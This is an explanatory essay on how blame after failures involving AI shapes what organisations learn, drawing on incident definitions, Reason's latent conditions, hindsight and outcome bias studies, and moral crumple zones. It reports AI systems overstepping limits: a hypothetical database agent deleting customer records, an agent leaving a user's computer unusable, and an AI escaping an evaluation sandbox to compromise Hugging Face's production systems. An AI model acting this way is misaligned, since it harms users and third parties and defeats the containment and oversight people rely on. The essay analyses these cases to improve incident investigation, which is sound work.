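# How blame after AI failures shapes what organisations learn

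## Incidents, causes and blame

Blame is a judgement that someone or something is at fault and deserves criticism or a penalty. Organisations make this judgement after most serious failures, and when an artificial intelligence (AI) system was involved, they usually blame either the person working with it or "the AI" itself. The choice matters to others too, because an organisation tends to fix whatever it has blamed. Researchers in aviation, medicine and nuclear power were studying this habit long before AI systems could do much damage, and most of the useful concepts come from them.

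### The events and the people in them

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. This definition follows the OECD, an intergovernmental body that has proposed a common format for reporting such events. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the harms that count: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The harm may be indirect, and because the definition includes "use", it covers cases where the system did what its designers intended.

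A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions differ on whether it counts as an incident. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared existing definitions and found that the OECD and the European Union's AI Act count harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes events that nearly caused it. They found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI, although older high-risk industries collect them routinely.

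An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by taking actions itself, such as running commands or using websites, whereas an ordinary chatbot returns text for a person to act on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds to the definition that an agent acts with little or no human oversight. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a small example in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes the user had not intended and left the computer unusable.

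The frontline operator is the person closest to the system when it fails, such as a safety driver in a self-driving car, a clinician reading a model's recommendation or an engineer running an agent. Safety researchers call this position the "sharp end". Cook and Woods use "blunt end" for the managers, designers, suppliers and regulators who decide what the operator has to work with.

### Four questions about one event

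Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its databases. The agent runs a command that deletes the customer records. Its account has permission to delete them, and the engineer who must approve its changes approved this one along with forty others. This case is enough to separate four questions that people often confuse.

What caused the deletion is a question of fact. A common test of whether a factor was a cause is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. By that test, the command, the permission and the approval were all causes. Whatever led the company to give one engineer forty-one changes to approve in an evening was an earlier cause.

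Fault depends on standards of conduct, and causing a failure is not enough to establish it. The engineer may be at fault for approving the changes without reading them, or may not be, if nobody could have read all forty-one in the time. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, treats causation as necessary for legal responsibility, but that does not make it sufficient. Many causes involve no fault. The psychologist James Reason, in *Human error* (2000), cites work on aircraft maintenance that judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with older disasters, describes failures that arise from interactions among components that each work correctly.

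Accountability is the duty to explain one's decisions and to put right what follows from them. After the deletion, the company owes its customers an explanation and their data back, even if every employee behaved reasonably. The agent cannot take on that duty. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) points out that engineers can alter, restrict or shut down a model after a bad action, but that the threat of losing a career or professional standing cannot restrain it beforehand, because it has neither.

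DeBardeleben's example is the break-in of July 2026, when an AI system in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped its test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He objects to the phrase "went rogue" because, on the evidence he had, the system was still pursuing the objective OpenAI had set; OpenAI had also made it less likely to refuse hacking tasks and relied on containment that failed.

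Of the four questions, only "What should change?" is about the future. The answer depends on which causes someone can alter, what that would require and what side effects it would have, so the most blameworthy person may be the least useful thing to change.

Official forms do not always separate cause from blame. The OECD's format requires reporters to state how the AI system relates to the incident, with options that include "direct cause", "contributing factor", "overreliance and intentional misuse" and "human error". The first two describe only causation, while the last two also involve a judgement about somebody's conduct. Perset and colleagues explain operator error partly in terms of an operator's lack of skill or inadequate monitoring. Reporters may tick several boxes, so they need not pick a single culprit. But anyone who counts the ticks will struggle to distinguish how often operators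 contributed to harm from how often they were at fault.

### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason is best known for sorting causes by when and where they arise. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), he used "active failures" for errors and rule violations that have an immediate bad effect, typically committed by front-line workers such as pilots, train drivers and control-room staff. A latent condition is a weakness left by earlier design, management or policy that does harm only when other things also go wrong. Reason called these weaknesses latent "failures" in 1990, but by 2000 he preferred "conditions" and wrote that the decisions behind them "may be mistaken, but they need not be".

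In the database case, the engineer's approval is an active failure, while the broad permission and the large number of approvals are latent conditions. Reason was writing about people, so applying his terms to the agent's command takes a little more care. Like an active failure, the command came right before the harm and had earlier causes. Ezell and colleagues trace an agent's "cognitive errors", such as misunderstanding a request, to system factors (its training, design and standing instructions) and contextual factors (such as more access than the task needs, or a web page with hostile instructions planted in it).

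Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice is normally harmless, but harm occurs when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Cook (1998) similarly states in *How Complex Systems Fail*, as a general rule, that catastrophe requires multiple failures.

Figures from nuclear power show that the label "human" can cover much more than operator error. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, analysed 180 significant events reported in 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It classed 52% of them as "human performance" problems. Within that category, deficient procedures or documentation made up the largest share, at 43%, while failure to follow procedures made up 16%. Reason estimated that operators initiated about 8% of all root causes, which matches 16% of 52%. Most of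 the other causes began in maintenance or in management decisions.

These percentages, including the 8%, depend on how far back the analysts looked and what they counted as a root cause. Reason also admitted that the terms of his own idea were vague, and that it would fail if investigators could identify latent conditions only after a particular accident. In the database company's case, the idea holds up only if someone could have distinguished the dangerous permission, before the deletion, from all the permissions that never caused harm.

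### Error as the conclusion and error as the starting point

*Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) contrasts two ways an investigator can view human error. On the old view, systems are basically safe and unreliable people are the main threat to them. On the new view, an error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system and itself needs explaining. People mostly did what made sense to them, given what they knew and the pressures they were under, and a new-view investigator has to find out why it made sense. In his handbook, *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, Dekker describes human error as the conclusion of an old-view investigation and the starting point of a new-view one.

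The handbook discusses at length a case in which prosecutors charged the pilots of a VIP jet after violent oscillations during a descent killed seven passengers who were not wearing seat belts. The pilots had treated a warning light for the pitch control system as a false alarm. They had also not switched on the seat-belt sign at the top of the descent, although the jet's procedures recommended it. Investigators could stop there and report human error as the cause.

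Further inquiry found that the jet had been flying with the fault for a long time and that no checklist covered the light. Slowing to below 260 knots would have avoided the oscillations, but no manual included that instruction. Pilots may also find it hard to insist on seat belts, because passengers on VIP jets expect to hold meetings on board and one of them is often the pilot's employer. Replacing the two pilots would have left the next crew flying an aircraft with the same fault.

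The pilots may still have been at fault. Dekker argues only that saying they could have slowed down does not explain why they did not. Whether they deserve punishment is a separate question, which some organisations settle with a "just culture" policy that protects honest error but not recklessness or sabotage. Under the new view, investigators can always look for a further cause, moving from the maintenance firm to a budget and then to a board, so every investigation needs a stop rule, a point at which the search ends.

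### Why shares of blame are a poor guide to prevention

After an accident people like to apportion blame in percentages. Putting numbers on the database case shows why those percentages say little about prevention. Suppose that the agent chooses a destructive command in 2% of its tasks. When it does, its permissions allow the command 10% of the time. When they allow it, no reviewer catches it 25% of the time. Each figure is conditional on the one before, so the risk of harm in any one task is their product:

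0.02 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0005

The risk is 0.05%, or one task in 2,000. Halving any one of the three figures halves it to one task in 4,000, regardless of who is at fault.

Suppose a committee assigns 70% of the blame to the reviewer, 20% to the agent and 10% to the administrator who set the permissions. The risk calculation doesn't use these percentages. The harm requires three things to happen at once, so preventing any one of them would remove all of the risk. The shares of risk that the company could prevent at each point therefore add up to 300%. Anyone who used the blame percentages to guide prevention would wrongly expect perfect reviewing to remove only 70% of the risk and perfect permissions only 10%.

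A better guide is how far each figure can fall for a given effort. The administrator might be able to remove deletion rights from most of the agent's accounts in an afternoon. If that cut the 10% to 1%, the risk would drop to one task in 20,000. Reviewers would have to miss only 2.5% of the dangerous commands that reach them to achieve the same result, which is unlikely when they approve changes in batches of forty-one. Otherwise, the company would have to reduce the agent's destructive commands to 0.2% of tasks, which it may be unable to do if another firm trained the model.

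In the same figures, reviewers catch three deletions and the permissions block thirty-six for every one that goes through. An organisation that records only harmful incidents therefore misses 39 of every 40 occasions on which the agent chose a destructive command.

Changing one factor in the calculation can change another. If reviewers relax because they know that permissions are tight, and start to miss 50% instead of 25%, they cancel the benefit of halving the permissions figure. Multiplying the factors also works only when harm requires all of them. If either of two faults can cause harm by itself, the risks roughly add up, and fixing the smaller one achieves little.

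### Repairing the instance and changing the conditions

After the deletion, the company could respond in the usual way, by blocking that command and sending the engineer on a course. According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, people who blame a bad outcome on erratic individuals call for removing them, retraining others, urging everyone to try harder and adding rules. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which can be swatted one at a time but keep coming, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

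In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, the organisation theorist Chris Argyris (1982) defined learning as identifying and correcting errors, and drew a related distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning. His example of single-loop learning was a thermostat set to 68 degrees, which turns the heat on or off to hold the room at that temperature without changing the setting. Double-loop learning involves questioning whether 68 degrees is the right setting.

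Blocking one command is single-loop learning. It is double-loop learning to ask why company policy lets a maintenance agent delete customer records at all, or why anyone counts a batch of forty-one approvals as a safeguard. The distinction is not always clear, because the company could prevent a whole class of incidents by withdrawing deletion rights from every agent it runs, without examining the policy that granted them. Double-loop learning is also not always necessary. Argyris thought that most learning in organisations is single-loop, because that is how the job gets done.

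He wrote that errors are much harder to identify and correct when the underlying objectives need re-examination or when "some department is going to get in trouble". His example was a large newspaper whose top managers treated each other as rivals and insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve the problem. A year after they got both, some errors had gone, but the harder ones had become less visible inside the new system. This single case, reported by the managers' own adviser, makes his explanation plausible but does not show how common the pattern is.

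Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, see the same pattern in organisations that use AI, which often record the lesson of an incident as another prohibition or guardrail. In their example, a customer-service system has a rule to show empathy before discussing solutions. It keeps offering sympathy to a customer who wants to know the amount of a refund, and the customer gets angrier. The obvious patch, a rule to show less empathy, would fail the next customer who wants sympathy. The more useful finding is that the system had no way to distinguish between the two kinds of customer. Li and Zhao offer this as a diagnosis and a method, and do not measure how often organisations make the mistake.

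### From outcome to lesson

An organisation learns from a bad outcome in several steps, and blame can affect any of them. People learn how the event ended, which affects how they judge the decisions that led to it. They settle on a culprit, human or machine. The investigation often stops at that culprit, and the organisation repairs what the investigation found. Everyone who watched this happen then decides what to report next time.

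## How knowing the outcome changes judgements of the decision

If the agent's command had hit an empty test table instead of the customer records, the engineer's forty-one approvals would have been the same, but nobody would have reviewed them. Colleagues who review them after the deletion know the outcome, which can distort their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it, and leads them to say that the engineer should have seen the deletion coming. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it ended badly, and it can occur even when everyone agrees on what the odds were.

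### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Research on hindsight bias began with *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff that a medical journal later reprinted (Fischhoff, 2003). Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage covered a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely and the mountains suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains.

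One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with an extra sentence at the end that stated one of four possible outcomes as fact, so three of those four groups got a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been, in the light of the passage. These are the average estimates from one run, with 20 students in each group:

| Possible outcome | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read that it happened |
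|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons like the ones in the table. Stating the ending raised the estimate of its likelihood in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its estimated odds, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had looked improbable. Serious accidents usually look improbable beforehand, so one would expect the most distortion in judgements about them.

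The ending also changed which facts students thought were important. They rated the relevance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. The statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 5.78 among students who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. This may matter more to an investigator than the shift in probabilities, because a line in an agent's log that looked routine on the evening of the deletion can look like a warning the next morning.

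In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave the stated outcome a higher probability than uninformed students did in 13 of 16 cases, by an average of 9.2 points, which was not reliably smaller than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In a third experiment, he asked students who knew the ending to guess the answers of students who did not, and their guesses for the stated outcome were 8.7 points too high. A manager who asks what the engineer should have expected that evening is attempting the same task.

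Trying to remember earlier predictions doesn't correct the problem either. In early 1972, just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, the same people tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had.

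Fischhoff's preferred explanation was that as soon as people learn the outcome, they combine it with everything else they know about the event, so they can no longer recover their earlier view. He also suggested that people may reason backwards from the outcome. He compared this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could get lost.

### How well the hindsight finding has held up

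Psychologists usually express the size of an effect like this as d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). It is easier to interpret when converted to the chance that a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group gives a higher answer than a randomly chosen person from the other group. If answers in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, that chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When d is zero, the chance is 50%.

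Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had different results. Chen and colleagues successfully repeated it in 2021 with 890 people and found an average d of 0.60, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. By the measure above, that d is a chance of about 66%. The same team also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found an average d of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

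Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgements made with and without the outcome. An exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons gave a d of 0.12, which means about a 53% chance that a randomly chosen person who knew the outcome would rate it as more likely than one who didn't. The reported confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided and may contain a misprint. FORRT's atlas lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, but both studies added the same extension on depressive symptoms, so Pinto's may well be an earlier report of the same project. If so, the atlas contains one success and one failure. Both teams set out to repeat the same experiment, so the difference in results may come from the participants, the language or the materials.

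Older reviews of the wider literature put the average effect between those two results. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of r = .17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a mean d of 0.39. These figures are on different scales, but with groups of equal size, an r of .17 converts to a d of about 0.35. Both reviews therefore imply a chance of roughly 60% that a random person who knows the outcome will judge it more likely than a random person who doesn't.

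The average may overstate the effect in an incident review, which deals with a case history that ended badly. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for general-knowledge ("almanac") questions than for real events or case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated what share of people would make a different decision because of the bias. Their estimates ranged from zero to a maximum of between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar people were with the task and what they learned about the outcome.

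### Rating a decision by its result

The evidence for outcome bias is stronger. The standard example is a 1988 study in which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students to evaluate a series of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. The man, or in another version his physician, decides to go ahead, and the operation either succeeds or fails.

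On these figures, the operation is the better choice. Even if the age of 70 applies only to patients who survive surgery, the man can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it. The outcome doesn't change this calculation. The description also states the 8% risk of death, so it is harder to argue that a failure reveals how dangerous the operation was.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this case online with 692 people. They showed each person only one ending, because Baron and Hershey's students had seen both and some gave matching answers after remembering their earlier rating. Participants rated the decision from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct). When the patient had decided, the average rating was 1.76 after a success and 0.90 after a failure (d = 0.77). A randomly chosen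 person who read about the success would rate the decision higher than one who read about the failure about 71% of the time. When the physician had decided, the averages were 1.81 and 0.45 (d = 1.10), and that probability was about 78%.

People rated the decision lower after a failure, but the average rating stayed on the favourable side of zero, so on the whole they did not consider it wrong.

Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether the outcome should count when evaluating a decision. The 44 people who said it should not were still affected by it, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96 and a d of 0.64. Because this group was so small, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Most participants said the outcome should count, and the average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". A reminder to be fair would therefore be unlikely to change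 their ratings.

Every group in the experiment learned the outcome, so the results cannot show whether failure lowered the ratings or success raised them. The experiment also used only one medical case. Participants held the decision-maker slightly more responsible for the decision after a success (6.01 out of 7) than after a failure (5.51), which is the opposite of what a simple account of blame would predict.

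### Expert reviewers

Most people who review serious incidents are professionals, but experience does not seem to stop the outcome from influencing their judgement. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 anaesthesia cases and wrote a second version of each, changing only the injury, from mild and reversible to severe and permanent or the reverse. Experienced anaesthesiologists were about 30% more likely to judge the care substandard when the outcome was severe.

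Cooper (1992) reports in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* that 112 reviewers took part and that each saw only one version of a case. The shift in judgements appeared whichever way the researchers had changed the injury. This rules out the objection that the patients with permanent injuries had received worse care.

Cooper also describes a follow-up in which pairs of reviewers independently read the same files. They agreed only slightly about the quality of care when the injury was temporary. Their agreement was fair to good when the injury was permanent, but this could be because reviewers tend to condemn the care in such cases. If two reviewers of the database deletion both call the engineer careless, their agreement is weak support for the verdict, since both know about the deletion.

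Supervisors of trainee doctors have shown the same tendency more recently. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 supervisors in Rotterdam to grade the reasoning in six invented cases. In one, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovers in one version and turns out to have a clot in the other. The oversight is the same in both, but across the six cases the average grade was 6.26 after good outcomes, above the Dutch pass mark of 6, and 5.25 after bad ones.

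In that experiment, about 97% of the points in the supervisors' written comments concerned the trainee's reasoning, yet supervisors made 31% more negative points when the patient had come to harm. Grading again after writing the comments made no difference. A review can therefore discuss only how a decision was made and still be harsher because the outcome was bad.

Lea, Budworth and colleagues also studied the choice of remedy in *Investigators are human too* (2025). Their 212 participants were members of the public, healthcare staff and patient safety experts. Each read about three hospital incidents, with investigation findings. The events and contributing factors stayed the same, but the patient's outcome varied between little or no harm, severe harm and death.

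The average rating of staff responsibility rose reliably but only slightly with the harm, from 2.99 to 3.16 to 3.25 on a five-point scale. The change in punishment was clearer. Participants could choose up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive. Among healthcare staff, 12.7% chose a punitive recommendation when there was little harm and 25.4% did when the patient died. Among the public, the share rose from 25% to 34%. Experts held staff less responsible overall, but the number who chose a punitive recommendation still rose from six to ten of the 41.

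In the survey, however, respondents rated how avoidable the incident was at about 4 out of 5 whatever happened to the patient, although Lea and colleagues had predicted that these ratings would rise with the severity of harm. A score for how far the chosen recommendations targeted the system instead of individuals fell only slightly as harm increased, and the drop could be due to chance.

Harm had a larger effect on whether people wanted an investigation. Participants rated the importance of investigating at 4.09 on average when there was little harm and 4.73 after a death, although there was as much to learn in both cases. Lea and colleagues argue that small effects can add up over an inquiry, because the outcome influences the decision to investigate, then the judgement of staff, then the recommendations. Their participants worked alone and answered once, so the survey did not test this.

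Some experts appear to resist hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) asked 52 first-year psychology students and 49 professionals who work with offenders to read about a man convicted of murdering his mother and to rate, from 0 to 100, his risk of reoffending at the time of his release. Students who were told that he later committed a violent offence gave an average rating of 78, compared with 57 for those who were not told what happened. The professionals' averages were 50 and 45, a difference that was not statistically significant.

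Weber and colleagues suggest that these professionals have learned caution because lawyers, judges and colleagues routinely challenge their assessments. That is plausible, and it would be encouraging for incident investigators who get similar scrutiny. But only 14 professionals were not told the outcome, and 22 were. The reported standard error is compatible with anything from a drop of about 10 points to a rise of about 20, and a rise of 20 would be nearly as large as the effect on students. The study also used only one case, and Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the 2004 meta-analysis found that expertise made no difference overall.

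Most of this evidence comes from outside AI, mainly from medicine and psychology experiments. The findings should apply most directly to judgements of people such as the engineer, whose position is similar to that of the trainee doctor or the anaesthesiologist. It is less certain that they apply to judgements of the agent, because no participants in these experiments rated a machine's decision.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

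Reviewers should not always ignore the result. A failure can tell them something about a decision when they cannot examine the decision itself. Suppose that 10% of approvals at the database company are careless, and that careless approvals end in failure 5% of the time and careful ones 1% of the time. Of every 1,000 approvals, 100 are careless and lead to five failures, while 900 are careful and lead to nine. Someone who knows only that an approval ended in failure should put the chance that it was careless at five in fourteen:

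(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.005 / 0.014 ≈ 36%

A failure should raise the estimated chance that the engineer was careless from 10% to 36%. But nine of the fourteen failures followed a careful approval, so a failure alone does not show that the engineer was careless. A success provides much less information, lowering the estimate only from 10% to about 9.6%. Someone who reads only the files on failures will find carelessness in 36% of them and may think it far more common in the company than it is.

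The outcome matters much less once reviewers can see how the decision was made. Suppose they see from the logs that the engineer opened the change and ran a test before approving it, which happens in 90% of careful approvals and 5% of careless ones. The chance of carelessness is then about 0.6% before they consider the outcome, and about 3% after they learn of the failure. The failure still multiplies the odds by five, but the chance stays small because it was very small to begin with. If reviewers see instead that the engineer approved all forty-one changes within a minute, they know that nobody read them, whether or not anything went wrong.

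This is why the size of the shift in the experiments is hard to defend. Aiyer's participants knew the risk and benefits of the operation, and van Sassen's supervisors could read all of the trainee's reasoning. When the file on a real incident has gaps, a reviewer may be justified in thinking somewhat worse of a decision after a failure. The amount of harm is usually weaker evidence about the decision than the fact that it failed. If the approval screen did not show which table would be deleted, whether the table held ten customer records or ten million is not evidence of how careful the engineer was.

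Fischhoff pointed out that an outcome can also teach people about the world. He imagined a judge who had seen four campaigns like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas had won. After another Gurkha victory, the judge could properly raise the estimated chance of their winning the next such campaign from two in four to three in five, by a simple count. Similarly, the database company should now raise its estimate of the chance that its agent will issue a destructive command. But it would be a mistake to assume that the engineer already had this higher estimate on the evening of the approvals.

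### What reduces these biases

Warning reviewers about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy, but it has a poor record. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective, concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, and van Sassen and colleagues also regard them as ineffective. In the 2004 meta-analysis, studies that tried to reduce the bias, by any method, did not find smaller effects than studies that didn't try.

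A more specific instruction may do better. Weber and colleagues told some students about the later offence but asked them to ignore it, since nobody could have known of it at the time of the assessment. Those students gave an average risk of 64, compared with 57 from students who knew nothing of the offence and 78 from those who knew of it and had no instruction. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants first judged an outcome with hindsight, at 58.85% on average, then lowered their estimates to 49.22% when asked to judge in foresight, a drop about as large as the usual bias. Fischhoff's second experiment, however, used an equally specific instruction and found almost no benefit. An investigation lead can reasonably ask reviewers what they would have expected at the time, but should not assume that the answer is free of hindsight.

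Another approach is to ask reviewers how the same situation might have turned out differently, or why their first judgement might be wrong. This fits Fischhoff's comparison with the maze, since it sends people back to look for the wrong turnings. Weber and colleagues describe this approach as best practice against hindsight bias. But the only successful test they report with forensic professionals concerned confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In his retrospective, Fischhoff says only that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives "might help".

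To counter outcome bias, reviewers can also start with the reasons for a decision. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others in which people relied less on the outcome when the researchers drew attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking for an evaluation. At the database company, reviewers would read about what the engineer was trying to do and what the screen showed before they read about the damage.

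Reviewers cannot be swayed by an outcome they do not know, and Fischhoff's first group, which read no ending, judged under that condition. Hiding the outcome is hard in practice because an investigation normally starts when something has gone wrong, and a reviewer who receives a file can guess as much. Lea and colleagues list it among the strategies that researchers still need to develop and test for incident investigations. Van Sassen and colleagues think that hiding the outcome is neither feasible nor desirable in everyday medical teaching, partly because supervisors gave more criticism when they knew of a bad outcome, and criticism tends to be specific enough to learn from. They recommend separating the grade from the written comments. An organisation could similarly have one person judge the engineer's decision without knowing the outcome, while others who know it look for the causes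 of the deletion.

Writing predictions down beforehand gives people a record to check their memory against. Such a record would have corrected those who misremembered their forecasts about Nixon's visits, but it may not change how obvious the result feels. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* summarises a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their work by recording their research questions and analysis plan before seeing the results. Preregistration was unrelated to how expected the researchers said their results had been (r = −.01). Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

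The study relied on researchers' own reports of their expectations, and it compared people who had chosen to preregister with people who had not. It doesn't show that a written forecast is useless in a dispute about the past. If the database company had estimated the chance of a wrongful deletion in writing before it gave the agent deletion rights, nobody could later claim that the danger had been obvious to everyone or that nobody had thought of it.

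Training has a modest effect on cognitive biases in general. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with students. Trained students did better than untrained ones, with an average g of 0.26 (g is a close relative of d). A randomly chosen trained student would outperform an untrained one about 57% of the time. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of producing a distorted result, and the reviewers could not say whether the benefit lasts outside the classroom. The average also covers many biases, so it does not directly estimate the effect on hindsight bias. Weber and colleagues mention that biases reduced by training tend to return gradually unless the training is repeated.

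## How blame is divided between people and automated systems

In the experiments on outcome bias, reviewers judged a doctor or trainee who had made the decision alone. Reviewers at the database company can divide blame among the agent that chose the command, the engineer who approved it, the firm that built the agent and the managers who gave it deletion rights. Some researchers have found that people put most of the blame on the human closest to such a failure, while others have found that people blame the machine. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what the person and the machine did in each study and in whom participants were allowed to blame.

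### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the person blamed protects the machine's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident, but had not shut the reactor down. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles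 Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. An Associated Press story on the official report mentioned the poor design of the control room only at the end.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall became so extreme that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew these sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. The French investigators listed the crew's training and the feedback the system gave the pilots among the causes, while American news reports focused on the pilots.

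Elish argues that the rules around automation can leave the operators as the only part of the system that can be at fault, though she doesn't deny that they made mistakes. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Regulators also certify the autopilot separately from the crew, and treat it as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault. Elish sees the same pattern in reactions to the safety driver after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

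Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the machine rather than its operators. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. When technicians typed certain commands quickly, the machine released radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it had not. The technicians could not have noticed the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely just after a highly publicised accident, and where operators could see that something was wrong but were in a poor position to correct it.

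These accidents show that operators can take blame in this way, but not how often they do. Elish chose her main cases because they fit the pattern, and she studied public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Her cases also can't show that operators were blamed because of automation. Newspapers might have blamed the pilots just as much for stalling an aircraft that had no autopilot. Testing this requires keeping the accident the same and changing who or what was in control.

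### When a machine hands over to a person

Avery (2022), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, ran experiments on handoffs, in which a machine passes control to a person. In the first experiment, 30 jury-eligible Americans read 16 short crash reports in which the car's AI had told the driver to take over at some point before the crash. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average was 12.5. The average was similar when the upper end of the scale stood for the AI's developers (12.5) or the company that created it (15.4), with 30 new participants each time.

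Avery calls this "fumble bias" because research on automation shows that people perform badly when they suddenly have to take control. But some of the drivers had been at the wheel for half an hour or more when they crashed, and the instructions described the AI as proven in tests and on the road. Blaming the driver isn't obviously a bias in those cases. The driving experiments also had no comparison in which one human handed over to another.

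In Avery's next experiment, 130 people read about a judge who set bail at $40,000 for a young Black man, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and auditors later suspected racial bias. Half the participants read that an AI had recommended the amount, and half that a human expert had. They rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser), and the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert (d = 0.41). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who read about the AI would put more of the fault on the judge about 61% of the time.

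This is better evidence that people are more lenient towards a machine, because the judge did the same thing in both versions. The shift was only about nine points. In the driving experiment, the average was 37 points from the middle of the scale, but that experiment had no human comparison, so it can't show how much of that distance was due to the AI.

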